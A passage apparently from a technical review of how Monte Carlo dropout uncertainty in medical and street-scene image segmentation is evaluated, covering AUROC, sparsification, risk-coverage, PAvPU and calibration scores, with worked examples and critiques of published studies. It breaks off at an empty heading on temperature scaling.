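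The curve only partly separates the quality of the uncertainty from the quality of the segmentation, although according to that paper it largely does. A random uncertainty map has a precision equal to the error rate, so the baseline is 0.05 for a network with 5% errors and 0.20 for one with 20%. An area of 0.30 would be good for the first network and mediocre for the second.

Many researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve when the target is rare, as errors usually are. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject this as a general rule and show that the measure can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more common. *Resolving power* (2023) explains that when the two measures disagree, the precision-recall area favours the method that does better among the highest-ranked items. It therefore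 suits a reviewer who will look only at the most uncertain few per cent of pixels, while AUROC is more suitable for testing whether variance orders all the pixels well.

### Removing the most uncertain pixels

Another family of scores measures how much the segmentation improves when a user discards the pixels with the highest uncertainty. In the example, removing the 100 flagged pixels lowers the error rate from 5% to 2.2%. Repeating this for every share of removed pixels gives a sparsification curve, which falls if the uncertainty is useful.

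Ilg, Çiçek and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow*, used such curves for networks that estimate how each pixel moves between two video frames. With one of their networks, removing the most uncertain 20% of pixels halved the average error. To compare networks, they also drew an oracle curve for each one, which removes the pixels with the largest true errors first. The gap between the two curves is the sparsification error, and AUSE is the area under it:

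AUSE = (1/N) × the sum over i = 1, …, N of [c(i) − c*(i)].

Here c(i) is the average error of the i least uncertain pixels, and c*(i) is the average error of the i pixels with the smallest true errors. If ranking pixels by uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by error, AUSE is 0. *Structured SIR* (2026), a paper on aligning medical scans, gives a formula of this form but sorts the voxels from most to least uncertain and averages the first i. Taken literally, the formula averages the errors of the voxels the user meant to remove and makes AUSE zero or negative, so anyone coding it should reverse the sort.

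In segmentation, each pixel's error is 0 or 1, and the oracle curve reaches zero once all the wrong pixels have been removed. In the example, removing 10% of the pixels leaves an error rate of 2.2%, compared with 0% for the oracle.

AUSE still depends on the network's accuracy after the oracle is subtracted. A random pixel order gives an AUSE of just under 0.05 for a network with 5% errors and just under 0.01 for one with 1%. The second network's score is about five times better, although neither uncertainty map carries any information about the errors. For this reason, *Image Fidelity is Not Field Fidelity* (2026), which reconstructs three-dimensional fields from projections, uses a normalised AUSE to compare rankings.

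Dreissig and colleagues found a more extreme case when they computed AUSE for each class, using IoU as the measure of performance and 30 dropout passes. One network never recognised a bicyclist, so its IoU for that class was 0 however many points they removed. The sparsification and oracle curves were therefore identical, which gave a perfect AUSE of 0. After they trained the network with more weight on rare classes, its IoU for bicyclists rose to 0.55, but its AUSE for predictive entropy worsened to 1.88.

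### Risk and coverage

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the pixels the user keeps (risk) against the share of pixels kept (coverage), and it contains the same information as a sparsification curve. The area under this curve, AURC, is calculated without subtracting the oracle curve, so a method can improve its AURC by ordering the pixels better or by making fewer errors. *U-SEG* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for segmentation, uses AURC for this reason.

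A method can rank its errors well and still segment poorly. In a table in *SegWithU* (2026), which scores uncertainty on the heart-scan dataset ACDC, test-time augmentation and a deep ensemble ranked errors almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.981. But test-time augmentation had a Dice score of only 0.66, against 0.91 for the ensemble, and its AURC was about three times as high (lower is better).

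Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. Each point on the curve is the number of errors divided by the number of pixels kept, so a wrong pixel with high confidence counts heavily at low coverage, where few pixels remain, and counts again at every later point. A common remedy is to subtract the best AURC that the same network could reach, but the result still depends on accuracy. When each error is 0 or 1, this difference equals AUSE, so the objection applies to AUSE as well.

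Their alternative, AUGRC, divides by all pixels instead of only the kept ones. It is the share of pixels that are wrong and accepted, averaged over all levels of coverage. A short argument connects it to AUROC. Pick one pixel at random, use its uncertainty as the threshold, and pick a second pixel at random. AUGRC is the chance that the second pixel is wrong and also less uncertain than the first. The second pixel is wrong with probability ε. If the first is right, the order is the wrong way round with probability 1 − AUROC. If the first is wrong too, the chance is one half. So

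AUGRC = ε(1 − ε)(1 − AUROC) + ε²/2.

In the example this gives 1.25%, compared with 2.5% for a random order and about 0.13% for a perfect one. A better order lowers AUGRC at any fixed error rate. Traub and colleagues tested 13 confidence scores on six classification datasets, and on five of the datasets the scores ranked differently under AUGRC than under AURC.

In all these curves, pixels with tied scores should enter or leave together. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes software that gave every item its own step on the curve, even where many items had the same confidence. This adds noise because the order within a tied group is arbitrary. Another program let the risk drop to zero at the end of the curve, which favoured methods with many ties there. Segmentation is prone to ties because the outputs of the passes may round to the same probability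 throughout the background.

### Uncertainty-error overlap

Overlap is the Dice score between the error map and the pixels flagged as uncertain. Jungo and Reyes (2019) proposed it in *Assessing Reliability and Challenges of Uncertainty Estimations for Medical Image Segmentation* to measure whether a model is uncertain where it makes mistakes and certain where it does not. They chose it because it ignores the large, correctly segmented background of medical images. Expected calibration error, the usual alternative, looked better on the dataset with more background.

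The overlap score depends on the threshold for flagging a pixel as uncertain, and Jungo and Reyes picked the best threshold for each method. With predictive entropy as the uncertainty, their dropout networks scored about 0.43 on both brain tumours and skin lesions. A user who has to fix the threshold in advance should expect a lower score. The number of flagged pixels also limits the score. If 50 pixels are wrong and 100 are flagged, the score is only 0.67 even when the flagged pixels include every error.

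### Scoring patches instead of pixels

Mukhoti and Gal introduced PAvPU and its two conditional probabilities in 2018. They scored small square patches because uncertainty occurs in regions of neighbouring pixels, and a user wants to know about the region. A patch is accurate if enough of its pixels have the right label, and uncertain if its average uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Counting the patches in each of the four combinations gives

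p(accurate given certain) = AC / (AC + IC),

p(uncertain given inaccurate) = IU / (IC + IU),

PAvPU = (AC + IU) / (AC + AU + IC + IU),

where A and I stand for accurate and inaccurate, and C and U for certain and uncertain.

They tested the measures on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes, with the segmentation network DeepLab-v3+. A patch of 4 × 4 pixels counted as accurate when at least about half of its pixels were right. The uncertainty threshold was the average uncertainty on the validation set.

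| Method and uncertainty score | p(accurate given certain) | p(uncertain given inaccurate) | PAvPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deterministic pass, entropy | 0.953 | 0.707 | 0.656 |
| MC dropout, predictive entropy | 0.987 | 0.896 | 0.786 |
| MC dropout, mutual information | 0.963 | 0.672 | 0.827 |

Dropout beat the single pass on all three measures when both used entropy. Entropy flagged 90% of the inaccurate patches and mutual information 67%, but mutual information had the higher PAvPU.

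The three published values in each row are enough to estimate the four counts, which explain the reversal. In both dropout rows, about 9% of the patches were inaccurate. Entropy flagged roughly 29% of all patches and mutual information roughly 20%, but the share of flagged patches that were inaccurate was nearly the same, 28% for entropy and 30% for mutual information. Mutual information thus gained PAvPU mostly by flagging fewer patches, as the empty map did in the worked example. A map that flagged nothing would have scored about 0.91 on this network, higher than any value in the table. Mukhoti and Gal's example images suggest that entropy's extra flags came from the edges of cars and pedestrians. Predictive entropy was high there as well as inside objects that confused the network, while mutual information was high mainly inside those objects.

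Since the result depends so much on the threshold, some researchers average over many thresholds. Singh and Principe (2022), in *Quantifying Model Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation using Operators in the RKHS*, varied the threshold from the lowest to the highest uncertainty in the data and reported the mean of each score. With 100 dropout passes, PAvPU ranged from 0.46 to 0.79 across four networks and two street-scene datasets. The lowest value came from a network whose map flagged on average only 5% of the inaccurate patches. Averaging avoids the arbitrary choice of one threshold, but the result still depends on how the thresholds are spaced. If they are equally spaced and a few patches have far higher variance than the rest, most thresholds flag almost nothing.

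### Why accurate models score near 0.5

Some studies set the threshold at the median uncertainty of the test patches, so that half of the patches are uncertain by construction. This limits the PAvPU that a model can reach. The certain half contains AC and IC, so, written as shares of all patches, AC = 0.5 − IC. Substituting this into the definition gives

PAvPU = 0.5 + IU − IC.

The best possible map puts every inaccurate patch in the uncertain half, which makes IC zero. If at most half of the patches are inaccurate, PAvPU therefore cannot exceed 0.5 plus the share of inaccurate patches, and it cannot fall below 0.5 minus that share. A model with 5% inaccurate patches must score between 0.45 and 0.55, whatever its uncertainty map.

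*Role-Based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models* (Krishnakumar N. and Sreevalsan-Nair, 2026) states this limit and reports all four patch counts for laser scans of streets and landscapes. It measures uncertainty by how unusual the local shape around each point is compared with the training data, not by dropout, so every network on a given dataset shares one uncertainty map. Three of its results show what PAvPU can hide.

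| Network and test area | Accurate patches | PAvPU | Highest possible PAvPU | Inaccurate patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small baseline network, Paris | 36% | 0.544 | 0.862 | 53% |
| PointNet++, Paris | 95% | 0.543 | 0.548 | 94% |
| PointNet++, Toronto | 93% | 0.490 | 0.567 | 42% |

The first two rows have practically the same PAvPU, but the uncertainty map flagged 94% of the inaccurate patches of PointNet++, an established network for point clouds, and only 53% of the small network's. Flagging half of the patches at random would catch 50%. On the Toronto data, the map did worse than chance on PointNet++, and this shows in PAvPU only as a value slightly below 0.5. The highest PAvPU on the Paris data, 0.702, came from a version of the small network that labelled only 41% of the points correctly.

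For accurate models, p(uncertain given inaccurate) is much easier to interpret, as long as the share of patches flagged as uncertain is fixed in advance. With a median threshold, it can range from 0 to 1 for these models, whatever their accuracy, and 0.5 is the value expected by chance.

### The 2024 critique of PAvPU

Ma, Rai and colleagues (2024) argued in *Re-thinking Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* that PAvPU mixes accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty. Even random uncertainty values produce some patches that are accurate and certain by chance, and how many depends on the model's accuracy. PAvPU scores are therefore not directly comparable between networks with different accuracy.

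They also object to using one threshold for all classes. Uncertainty is usually much higher for rare classes, such as pedestrians, than for roads and buildings. A single threshold therefore marks most patches from rare classes as uncertain, and the model then gets a higher PAvPU if it labels them wrongly. They recommend reporting results for each class. Another objection is that accuracy depends only on the most probable class, while entropy depends on the probabilities of all classes, so even a sensible entropy map need not match the error map.

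To remove the element of luck, they propose the PAvPU Surplus:

Surplus = 2 × covariance(accurate, certain) / standard deviation(accurate),

where "accurate" and "certain" are 1 or 0 for each patch. If uncertainty is unrelated to accuracy, the covariance is zero. In the worked example the surplus is 0.23 for the variance map and 0 for both the random and the empty map, so it puts them in the right order where PAvPU does not.

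Ma and colleagues tried both scores on eight segmentation networks with dropout, using 20 passes per image on Cityscapes. The scores sometimes ranked the networks differently. DeepLabv3+ had a slightly higher PAvPU than APCNet (0.686 against 0.678) but a lower surplus (0.264 against 0.282). The scores differed most clearly in patches that contain more than one class, which lie along the edges of objects. For both networks, PAvPU was higher there than for any single class, at about 0.85, but the surplus was almost exactly zero. The uncertainty therefore didn't help identify which edge patches were wrong, despite the high PAvPU. With larger patches, the surplus for DeepLabv3+ rose only to 0.03 and 0.07.

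The surplus still depends on a threshold. Ma and colleagues used the median and attributed it to Mukhoti and Gal, though they used the mean of the validation set. Uncertainty maps usually have many low values and a few very high ones, so the mean lies above the median and flags fewer patches. PAvPU values from studies that chose different thresholds are therefore not comparable, even on the same dataset.

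## What have direct tests found, and why do they seem to disagree?

Direct tests of Monte Carlo dropout seem to disagree. On brain tumours, one researcher found a rank correlation of about 0.12 between variance and error, while another group found an AUROC of about 0.97 for entropy. In a study of spinal infections, the correlation was 0.74. Most of this spread comes from the choice of score and from whether one observation is a pixel, a whole patient or something else. But variance does track error poorly along the edges of objects.

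### Weak correlations on brain tumours

Saumya B compared the variance at each pixel directly with the error at that pixel. The data were 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, each with one of three types of brain tumour. Radiologists had outlined the tumours by hand. Saumya B split the slices 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets without grouping them by patient, so images of the same tumour could end up in both the training and test sets, which makes the test easier than one on new patients.

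The U-Net had dropout at a rate of 0.3 after every step that shrinks or enlarges the image. Saumya B trained it four times, once on the original slices and three times with half of the training slices randomly flipped, rotated by up to 15° or rescaled by up to 20%. Each test slice then went through the network 50 times. Averaging the 50 outputs and applying a cut-off of 0.5 gave the segmentation under test.

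The table gives the average correlations over the test slices. Precision is the share of predicted tumour pixels that are tumour, and recall is the share of tumour pixels the network found.

| Training slices | Precision | Recall | Pearson, whole slice | Pearson, tumour edge | Spearman, whole slice | Spearman, tumour edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.856 | 0.779 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.112 | −0.005 |
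| Flipped | 0.875 | 0.713 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.120 | 0.035 |
| Rotated | 0.871 | 0.736 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.117 | 0.045 |
| Rescaled | 0.884 | 0.742 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.114 | 0.017 |

Altering the training slices changed the average Pearson correlation by less than 0.05. The changes were statistically significant, but Saumya B considers them too small to matter. The paper concludes that variance is a poor proxy for error in this setting, especially at tumour edges, and suggests that predictive entropy or mutual information, neither of which it tested, might do better.

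### Why a good ranking can give a correlation of 0.12

When errors are rare, no uncertainty map can reach a high Spearman correlation with a binary error map, even if it ranks every wrong pixel above every right one. The variance has a different value at almost every pixel and the error map has only two values, so their ranks can't match closely. A correlation of 0.12 therefore doesn't necessarily mean the variance is close to useless.

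The limit follows from the formula for the Pearson correlation in the previous section, because Spearman's version is the same calculation on ranks. Suppose W pixels are wrong and R are right, n in total, and no two have the same variance. On average, a wrong pixel has AUROC × R right pixels below it and (W − 1)/2 wrong ones. A right pixel has (1 − AUROC) × W wrong pixels below it and (R − 1)/2 right ones. Subtracting gives the gap between the average ranks of wrong and right pixels:

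gap = n × (AUROC − 1/2).

The ranks run from 1 to n, so for a large image their standard deviation is n/√12. Putting both into the Pearson formula gives

Spearman = √(3ε(1 − ε)) × (2 AUROC − 1),

where ε is the error rate. The factor 2 AUROC − 1 measures only the quality of the ranking. It is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The square root depends only on the error rate, and it is the highest Spearman correlation that any uncertainty map can reach.

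| Error rate | Highest possible Spearman | Spearman if AUROC is 0.85 | Spearman if AUROC is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

The Spearman correlation between uncertainty and error is more than twice as high for a map with an AUROC of 0.85 on a network with a 5% error rate as for a better map, with an AUROC of 0.95, on a network with a 0.6% error rate.

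Saumya B published neither an error rate nor an AUROC, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of both. Tumour made up 1.66% of the pixels in a sample of the training masks. With a precision of 0.856 and a recall of 0.779, about 0.37% of all pixels are missed tumour and about 0.22% are false alarms, so roughly 0.6% of pixels are wrong. At that error rate, the highest possible Spearman correlation is 0.13. The measured value of 0.112 is 84% of that maximum, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92. The same calculation gives about 0.93 for each of the other three networks.

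Wong and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.975 for predictive entropy in two networks. Their brain scans were also mostly background. If 0.5% of their voxels were wrong, an AUROC of 0.977 would correspond to a Spearman correlation of 0.12. The two studies seem to disagree mainly because they used different scores.

The Pearson correlations support the same reading. At an error rate of 0.6%, a correlation between 0.30 and 0.38 means that the average variance of misclassified pixels is four to five standard deviations above that of correctly classified pixels. The correlation is low because correctly classified pixels outnumber misclassified ones by more than 150 to 1.

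The AUROC estimate of 0.92 to 0.93 is approximate. If many background pixels have exactly the same variance, the maximum possible correlation rises and the estimate falls, to about 0.90 if half of all pixels share one value and about 0.80 if 80% do. Averaging over slices could make the true AUROC higher than the estimate, because error rates vary between slices and the average of the slices' maximum correlations is lower than the maximum at the average error rate. The estimate also uses the tumour share from the training slices, not the test slices.

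The limit exists only because the error map is binary. *Brain Latent Progression*, which describes a diffusion model that predicts a patient's future brain scan, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.63 between uncertainty and error across voxels. Its error is the squared difference between the predicted and real scans, which is continuous, so the correlation could approach 1. The calculation excludes the background because it would inflate the result. In segmentation, a large, easy background can instead lower Spearman's correlation, because it lowers the error rate and therefore the limit.

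### The variance finds the edge but not the errors on it

Rare errors can't explain the results at the tumour edge. The average variance on the predicted outline was 9 to 20 times the average over the slice, so the outlines were bright on the variance maps, but the Spearman correlation between variance and error was between −0.005 and 0.045.

Errors are usually common along an outline, so the highest possible correlation there is large. The paper does not report the error rate on the edge. If 10% of the edge pixels were wrong, the maximum correlation would be 0.52, and the best of the four correlations would correspond to an AUROC of 0.54. If 30% were wrong, the maximum would be 0.79 and the AUROC 0.53. Even at an implausibly low 2%, the AUROC would stay below 0.60.

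An uncertainty map can score well over the whole slice and still fail at the tumour's edge. Suppose a bright band around the tumour outline contains 90% of the wrong pixels and 5% of the right ones, and the variance orders pixels at random both inside and outside the band. The AUROC over the whole slice is still 0.925. At an error rate of 0.6%, the Spearman correlation is 0.11, almost the same as in Saumya B's study. The map only shows where the band is. About one pixel in ten inside it is wrong, against fewer than one in a thousand elsewhere, but the map doesn't help a reviewer choose among the pixels in the band. Maganti similarly describes dropout uncertainty as marking large regions as somewhat uncertain instead of locating the errors precisely.

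The softmax is a likely reason. As shown earlier, it amplifies disturbances most where the mean probability is 0.5, which makes the outline stand out from the rest of the slice. Along the outline, the mean probability is usually close to 0.5, so the amplification hardly differs between pixels. The variance was fairly even there, and its standard deviation was only a quarter to a third of its mean. If the averaged probabilities were also calibrated, every pixel on the outline would have a similar chance of being wrong, and no score based on those probabilities could separate the errors from the correct pixels.

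The edge test is also limited because it scores only the pixels on the predicted outline, not the distance between that outline and the true one. If a network draws a tumour five pixels too small on one side, the tumour pixels on its outline are correctly labelled, and most of the missed tissue lies further out, beyond the pixels the test scores. This could have happened often, since by the estimate above, missed tumour made up between 63% and 74% of the wrong pixels in the four networks.

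Maganti and Gowda (2026), in *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, tested dropout variance on two datasets of retinal blood vessels, one of skin lesions and one of colon polyps. Over whole images, the variance from 50 dropout passes had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.88. This is lower than the estimate for Saumya B's brain slices, perhaps because these structures usually fill more of the image and leave less background that is easy to classify.

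They also analysed boundaries and thin structures separately, using labels from a second observer. The failures there were partly, but not entirely, tied to ambiguity in the annotations. Where two observers label a pixel differently, whether the network is right depends on which of them drew the reference mask, and no uncertainty score can predict that from the image. Some of the failure at edges therefore comes from the reference labels, and a better score would not remove it.

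Ma and colleagues' surplus, like the variance, fails at edges. On street scenes, it was almost exactly zero for patches that contained more than one class.

Scores over the whole image can hide this problem. *Spatially-Aware Evaluation of Segmentation Uncertainty* (Zeevi, Lieffrig and colleagues, 2025) compared two uncertainty maps for each prostate scan, both made with 30 dropout passes. One used a high dropout rate everywhere and spread uncertainty over the image. The other used rates that adapt to each layer and concentrated uncertainty along the boundaries. The paper compared both maps with the same error map, from the network without dropout. The boundary map had the higher AUROC in 73% of cases, but its average advantage was only 1.0%.

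Zeevi and colleagues treat the boundary map as the better one and propose new scores that rank it higher. One of them, boundary uncertainty concentration, is the average uncertainty near the predicted boundary divided by the sum of that average and the average elsewhere. It doesn't use the error map, so a map whose boundary is 9 to 20 times as bright as the rest, like Saumya B's, would score between 0.90 and 0.95 even if it carried no information about which boundary pixels are wrong. Another score, SPACE, does depend on where the errors are, because it is the average difference between blurred versions of the uncertainty and error maps. The boundary map got the better SPACE score in 96% of cases.

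### Certain and uncertain pixels in prostate scans

Some clinics deliver prostate radiotherapy with a machine that combines an MRI scanner and a radiation source. Clinicians must outline the organs again at each session while the patient lies in position, so a map that helped them find segmentation errors quickly would save time. Van Lente, Pluim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, tested whether dropout can provide such a map.

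Their U-Net learned its own dropout rates, which averaged 0.09, and they ran 50 passes per image. They trained it on 124 scans from 22 patients, validated it on 27 scans from 4 patients, and tested it on 65 scans from 10 patients. Average Dice scores were 0.86 for the prostate region that the radiation targets, 0.95 for the bladder and 0.87 for the rectum.

They measured uncertainty by entropy, not variance, using only each structure's own term in the predictive entropy, −m log m, where m is the structure's averaged probability. For all three structures, at least 70% of the wrong predictions had a value above 0.10, and at least 97% of the correct ones had a value of 0.05 or less. The separation is clear, but correct predictions include all the easy background. If 1% of pixels were wrong, a cut-off of 0.10 would catch errors covering at least 0.7% of the image, but could also falsely flag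 up to 3% of the image, or about four correct pixels for each wrong one.

Van Lente and colleagues then split the pixels into certain and uncertain groups, using thresholds from 0.30 to 0.36, and computed each group's Dice score. The certain group scored much higher at every threshold. As the threshold rose, the uncertain group's score fell quickly, while the certain group's fell only slightly. They take the widening gap as evidence that uncertainty detects incorrect predictions.

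Part of that widening follows from the formula. With natural logarithms, which fit the published values, −m log m peaks at 0.368, where the probability is 0.37, and falls to 0.347 at a probability of 0.5. Any threshold above 0.347 therefore selects only pixels where the structure's probability is below one half. If the only other likely class is the background, the network labels all these pixels as background. The uncertain group then contains no correctly predicted pixels of the structure, and its Dice score is zero if it includes any missed pixel. This would happen even if the passes carried no useful information. The shares of right and wrong pixels above and below fixed thresholds are better evidence.

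The uncertainty was highest at the borders of the organs, as in the brain slices. In one of the paper's example scans, the network outlined the rectum correctly but with high uncertainty, and in another, both the errors and the uncertainty covered much of the target region. Van Lente and colleagues accept that borders will always be uncertain and advise clinicians to look for larger uncertain areas as well.

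One medical physicist corrected all the reference masks. The group chose to use a single expert, arguing that several would introduce random differences that an uncertainty estimate could not capture. Using one expert probably made the test easier. The sample was also small, since the 65 test scans came from only ten patients.

On scans of ten healthy volunteers, taken with different MRI settings, the same network's Dice scores fell to 0.65, 0.78 and 0.64, and every one of these scans had higher mean mutual information than any patient scan. The volunteers' scans differed from the patients' in both image contrast and anatomy, so the result does not show which difference raised the uncertainty. The comparison was also between whole scans, and uncertainty can identify an unfamiliar scan without showing where the segmentation is wrong.

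### When one observation is a whole patient

The correlation of 0.74 for spinal infections comes from *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The group trained five networks on scans of 160 patients from one hospital and tested them on 50 patients from two others. Each network made 30 passes with dropout, and they computed predictive entropy from all 150 outputs. The uncertainty therefore includes disagreement between separately trained networks, which dropout alone does not measure.

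They ranked the 50 patients by average uncertainty and divided them into three groups.

| Patients, by average uncertainty | Number | Pixel error rate | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 17 | 2.1% | 0.91 |
| Middle third | 17 | 8.7% | 0.85 |
| Highest third | 16 | 18.4% | 0.78 |

The thirds are groups of patients, not pixels, so 18.4% is the error rate for the most uncertain third of patients. The table shows that patients with high average uncertainty have worse segmentations, which is useful for deciding whose scan to check first. It doesn't show where the errors lie within a scan.

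The paper describes its Spearman correlation of 0.74 as being between uncertainty maps and pixel-level error rates, but doesn't state what counts as one observation. Individual pixels are unlikely. The error rate averaged over the three groups is just under 10%, which by the formula above limits a pixel-level Spearman correlation to about 0.51. To reach 0.74, at least 24% of the pixels would have to be wrong, or more than 80% would have to have exactly the same uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval, from 0.63 to 0.82, is also about as wide as one would expect from 90 or so independent observations, and far wider than millions of pixels treated as independent would give. The correlation probably compares patients, slices or bins of pixels, so it cannot be compared with Saumya B's 0.12.

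The error rates are hard to interpret. If they were shares of all pixels in the image, the reported Dice scores and sensitivities would imply that the infection filled about 12% of the image in the lowest third, 28% in the middle third and 39% in the highest, which is implausible for a lesion on a spine scan. The order of the groups is still informative, because the Dice scores fall in the same order, but the percentages should not be compared with error rates from other studies.

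Other tests that compare whole images or body parts also disagree. *Validation of musculoskeletal segmentation model with uncertainty estimation*, a study of CT scans from hip to knee, found an average correlation of −0.69 between the variance over ten dropout passes and the Dice score, meaning that more uncertain segmentations tended to overlap less with the reference. The entropy of a single pass correlated about as strongly with the Dice score, at −0.71.

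By contrast, Bricout, Hardman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond segmentation accuracy*, found only weak rank correlations, below 0.4 in absolute value, between the Dice score and either the variance or the entropy. They trained a U-Net on 162 ultrasound images of a test object with fluid-filled pipes, used to check scanners, and ran 20 passes per image. The average variance was below 0.01 in every round of testing. They suggest that it may have been low because the test images were too similar to the training images, or because of the dropout settings. A low average is not a fault in itself, since Saumya B's slices averaged 0.003 to 0.004.

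Object size can also weaken such correlations. Suppose a network draws every round object one pixel too small in radius. An object with a radius of 10 pixels then has a Dice score of 0.90, and one with a radius of 40 pixels has 0.97. The larger object's outline is four times as long. If the variance is high along every outline, the larger object has about four times as much total variance and about four times as many wrong pixels, despite its better Dice score. An image's average variance would therefore track its error rate correctly but rank the images by Dice score in the wrong order.

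## Is the uncertainty calibrated as well as correctly ordered?

AUROC depends only on how an uncertainty map ranks the pixels, not on the size of its values. The size matters to a user who wants to read the values as chances of error or apply one threshold to scans from several hospitals. An uncertainty score is calibrated if its values match the observed error rates, so that about 20% of the pixels given a 20% chance of error are wrong.

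### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Most calibration tests examine the averaged probability. A pixel's confidence is the averaged probability of its predicted class, which for two classes is the larger of m and 1 − m. A reliability diagram sorts the pixels into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy, the share of its pixels with the right label, against its average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the network is calibrated and below it if the network is overconfident.

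Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of pixels in each bin:

ECE = Σ (pixels in bin / all pixels) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Take 1,000 hypothetical pixels in and around a tumour.

| Confidence bin | Pixels | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
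| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.056 |

The ECE is 0.081. Every gap has the same sign, so the network is overconfident by about eight percentage points.

With two classes, one can also bin pixels by foreground probability and compare it with the share of pixels that really are foreground. Mixing this version with the one that compares confidence with accuracy can produce a large gap even where the prediction is good. Maganti defines a bin's confidence as its mean predicted probability and its accuracy as the share of correct pixels. If the predicted probability is that of the foreground, a correctly labelled background pixel with a probability of 0.01 would show a gap of 0.99. The small ECE values in the same paper suggest that the code used a more sensible calculation than the formula.

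Other scores change the bins or the weights. Maximum calibration error is the largest single gap, 0.10 in the example. Average calibration error gives every bin the same weight and is 0.077 here. Adaptive calibration error uses bins with equal numbers of pixels. Both average and adaptive calibration error are abbreviated as ACE. *CARD* (2026), a method for calibrating MRI segmentation, uses ACE for the adaptive version, while *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) uses it for the average. The number of bins may matter less. In the second paper, increasing it from 20 to 50 hardly changed the ECE, and the ranking of the methods stayed stable.

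### A low ECE leaves the variance untested

The ECE depends on the stochastic passes only through their mean. Replacing each pass's probabilities at a pixel with their average over all passes would reduce the variance to zero but leave the segmentation, error map, reliability diagram and ECE unchanged. A low ECE is therefore compatible with any variance map that the averaged probabilities allow, including one that is zero everywhere.

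Two methods can be equally well calibrated but differ in how well their uncertainty identifies errors. In Maganti's tests on retinal vessels, thirty dropout passes and six flipped or rotated copies of each image gave the same ECE, 0.035, and almost the same error rate, 6.6% and 6.4%. But the AUROC for finding errors was 0.722 for the mutual information of the dropout passes and 0.881 for the variance over the copies. According to *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026), several evaluations have also found that good calibration does not imply good error detection.

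### Uncertainty calibration error

To test the uncertainty score itself, one can bin the pixels by uncertainty and compare each bin's average uncertainty with its error rate. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2019), in *Well-calibrated Model Uncertainty with Temperature Scaling for Dropout Variational Inference*, proposed this as the uncertainty calibration error (UCE):

UCE = Σ (pixels in bin / all pixels) × |error rate − average uncertainty|.

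If the uncertainty is 1 minus the confidence, UCE equals ECE. Laves and colleagues instead used normalised entropy, the predictive entropy divided by its largest possible value, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Normalised entropy differs from the probability of error, so the UCE penalises even a calibrated network. If such a network is 90% confident and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other classes, it will be wrong 10% of the time, but its normalised entropy will be 0.47 with two classes, 0.24 with ten and 0.17 with a hundred. The penalty is largest in two-class problems, which include much of medical segmentation.

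The follow-up, *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (Laves, Ihler and colleagues, 2020), acknowledged that entropy need not match the error rate, but argued that a less uncertain prediction should still be less likely to be wrong. A major machine-learning conference rejected the paper, and the group published the reviews with it. One reviewer objected that nothing connected normalised entropy to the error rate. Another pointed out that ECE and UCE are both biased estimates, and that the bias depends on the model. Part of the bias arises because the formula takes absolute values, so the small gaps that even a perfectly calibrated model shows by chance add up instead of cancelling.

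In reply, Laves and colleagues described a model that gives 50% to each of two equally common classes on every input. Its ECE is 0 but its UCE is 50%, which they saw as an advantage of UCE because such a model is useless. But the model is calibrated, since it is wrong exactly as often as its probabilities imply. Its UCE is high because normalised entropy is 1 for a prediction with an even chance of being right.

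### Turning a variance into a chance of error

Raw variance errs in the opposite direction, because it cannot exceed 0.25 while the chance of error for two classes can reach 0.5. As shown earlier, the average variance also never exceeds the error rate when the averaged probabilities are calibrated.

No fixed multiplier corrects this in general. In the earlier worked example, 30% of the 100 flagged pixels were wrong, as were 2.2% of the other 900. Suppose the average variances of these groups are 0.12 and 0.002. The UCE of the raw variance is then 0.036. Multiplying the variance by four makes it range from 0 to 1, but gives 0.48 for the flagged pixels, which is too high, and 0.008 for the others, which is too low. The correct multipliers would be 2.5 for the flagged pixels and 11 for the others.

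The remedy is to learn the conversion from variance to probability of error on labelled images that the network did not train on. Isotonic regression fits the best non-decreasing curve, so a pixel with higher variance never gets a lower probability of error, though pixels with different variances can get the same one.

Calibration alone does not make the result useful. If the variance had no relation to error, the fitted curve would be flat, and every pixel would get the overall error rate. That map would be perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.5. Jungo and Reyes came close to this case when they trained a network to predict its own noise variance, then rescaled the variance and converted it into a probability. On brain tumours, this network's ECE was 1.13%, not much worse than the ordinary network's 0.93%, but its uncertainty-error overlap was 0.05, against 0.43.

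### Temperature scaling

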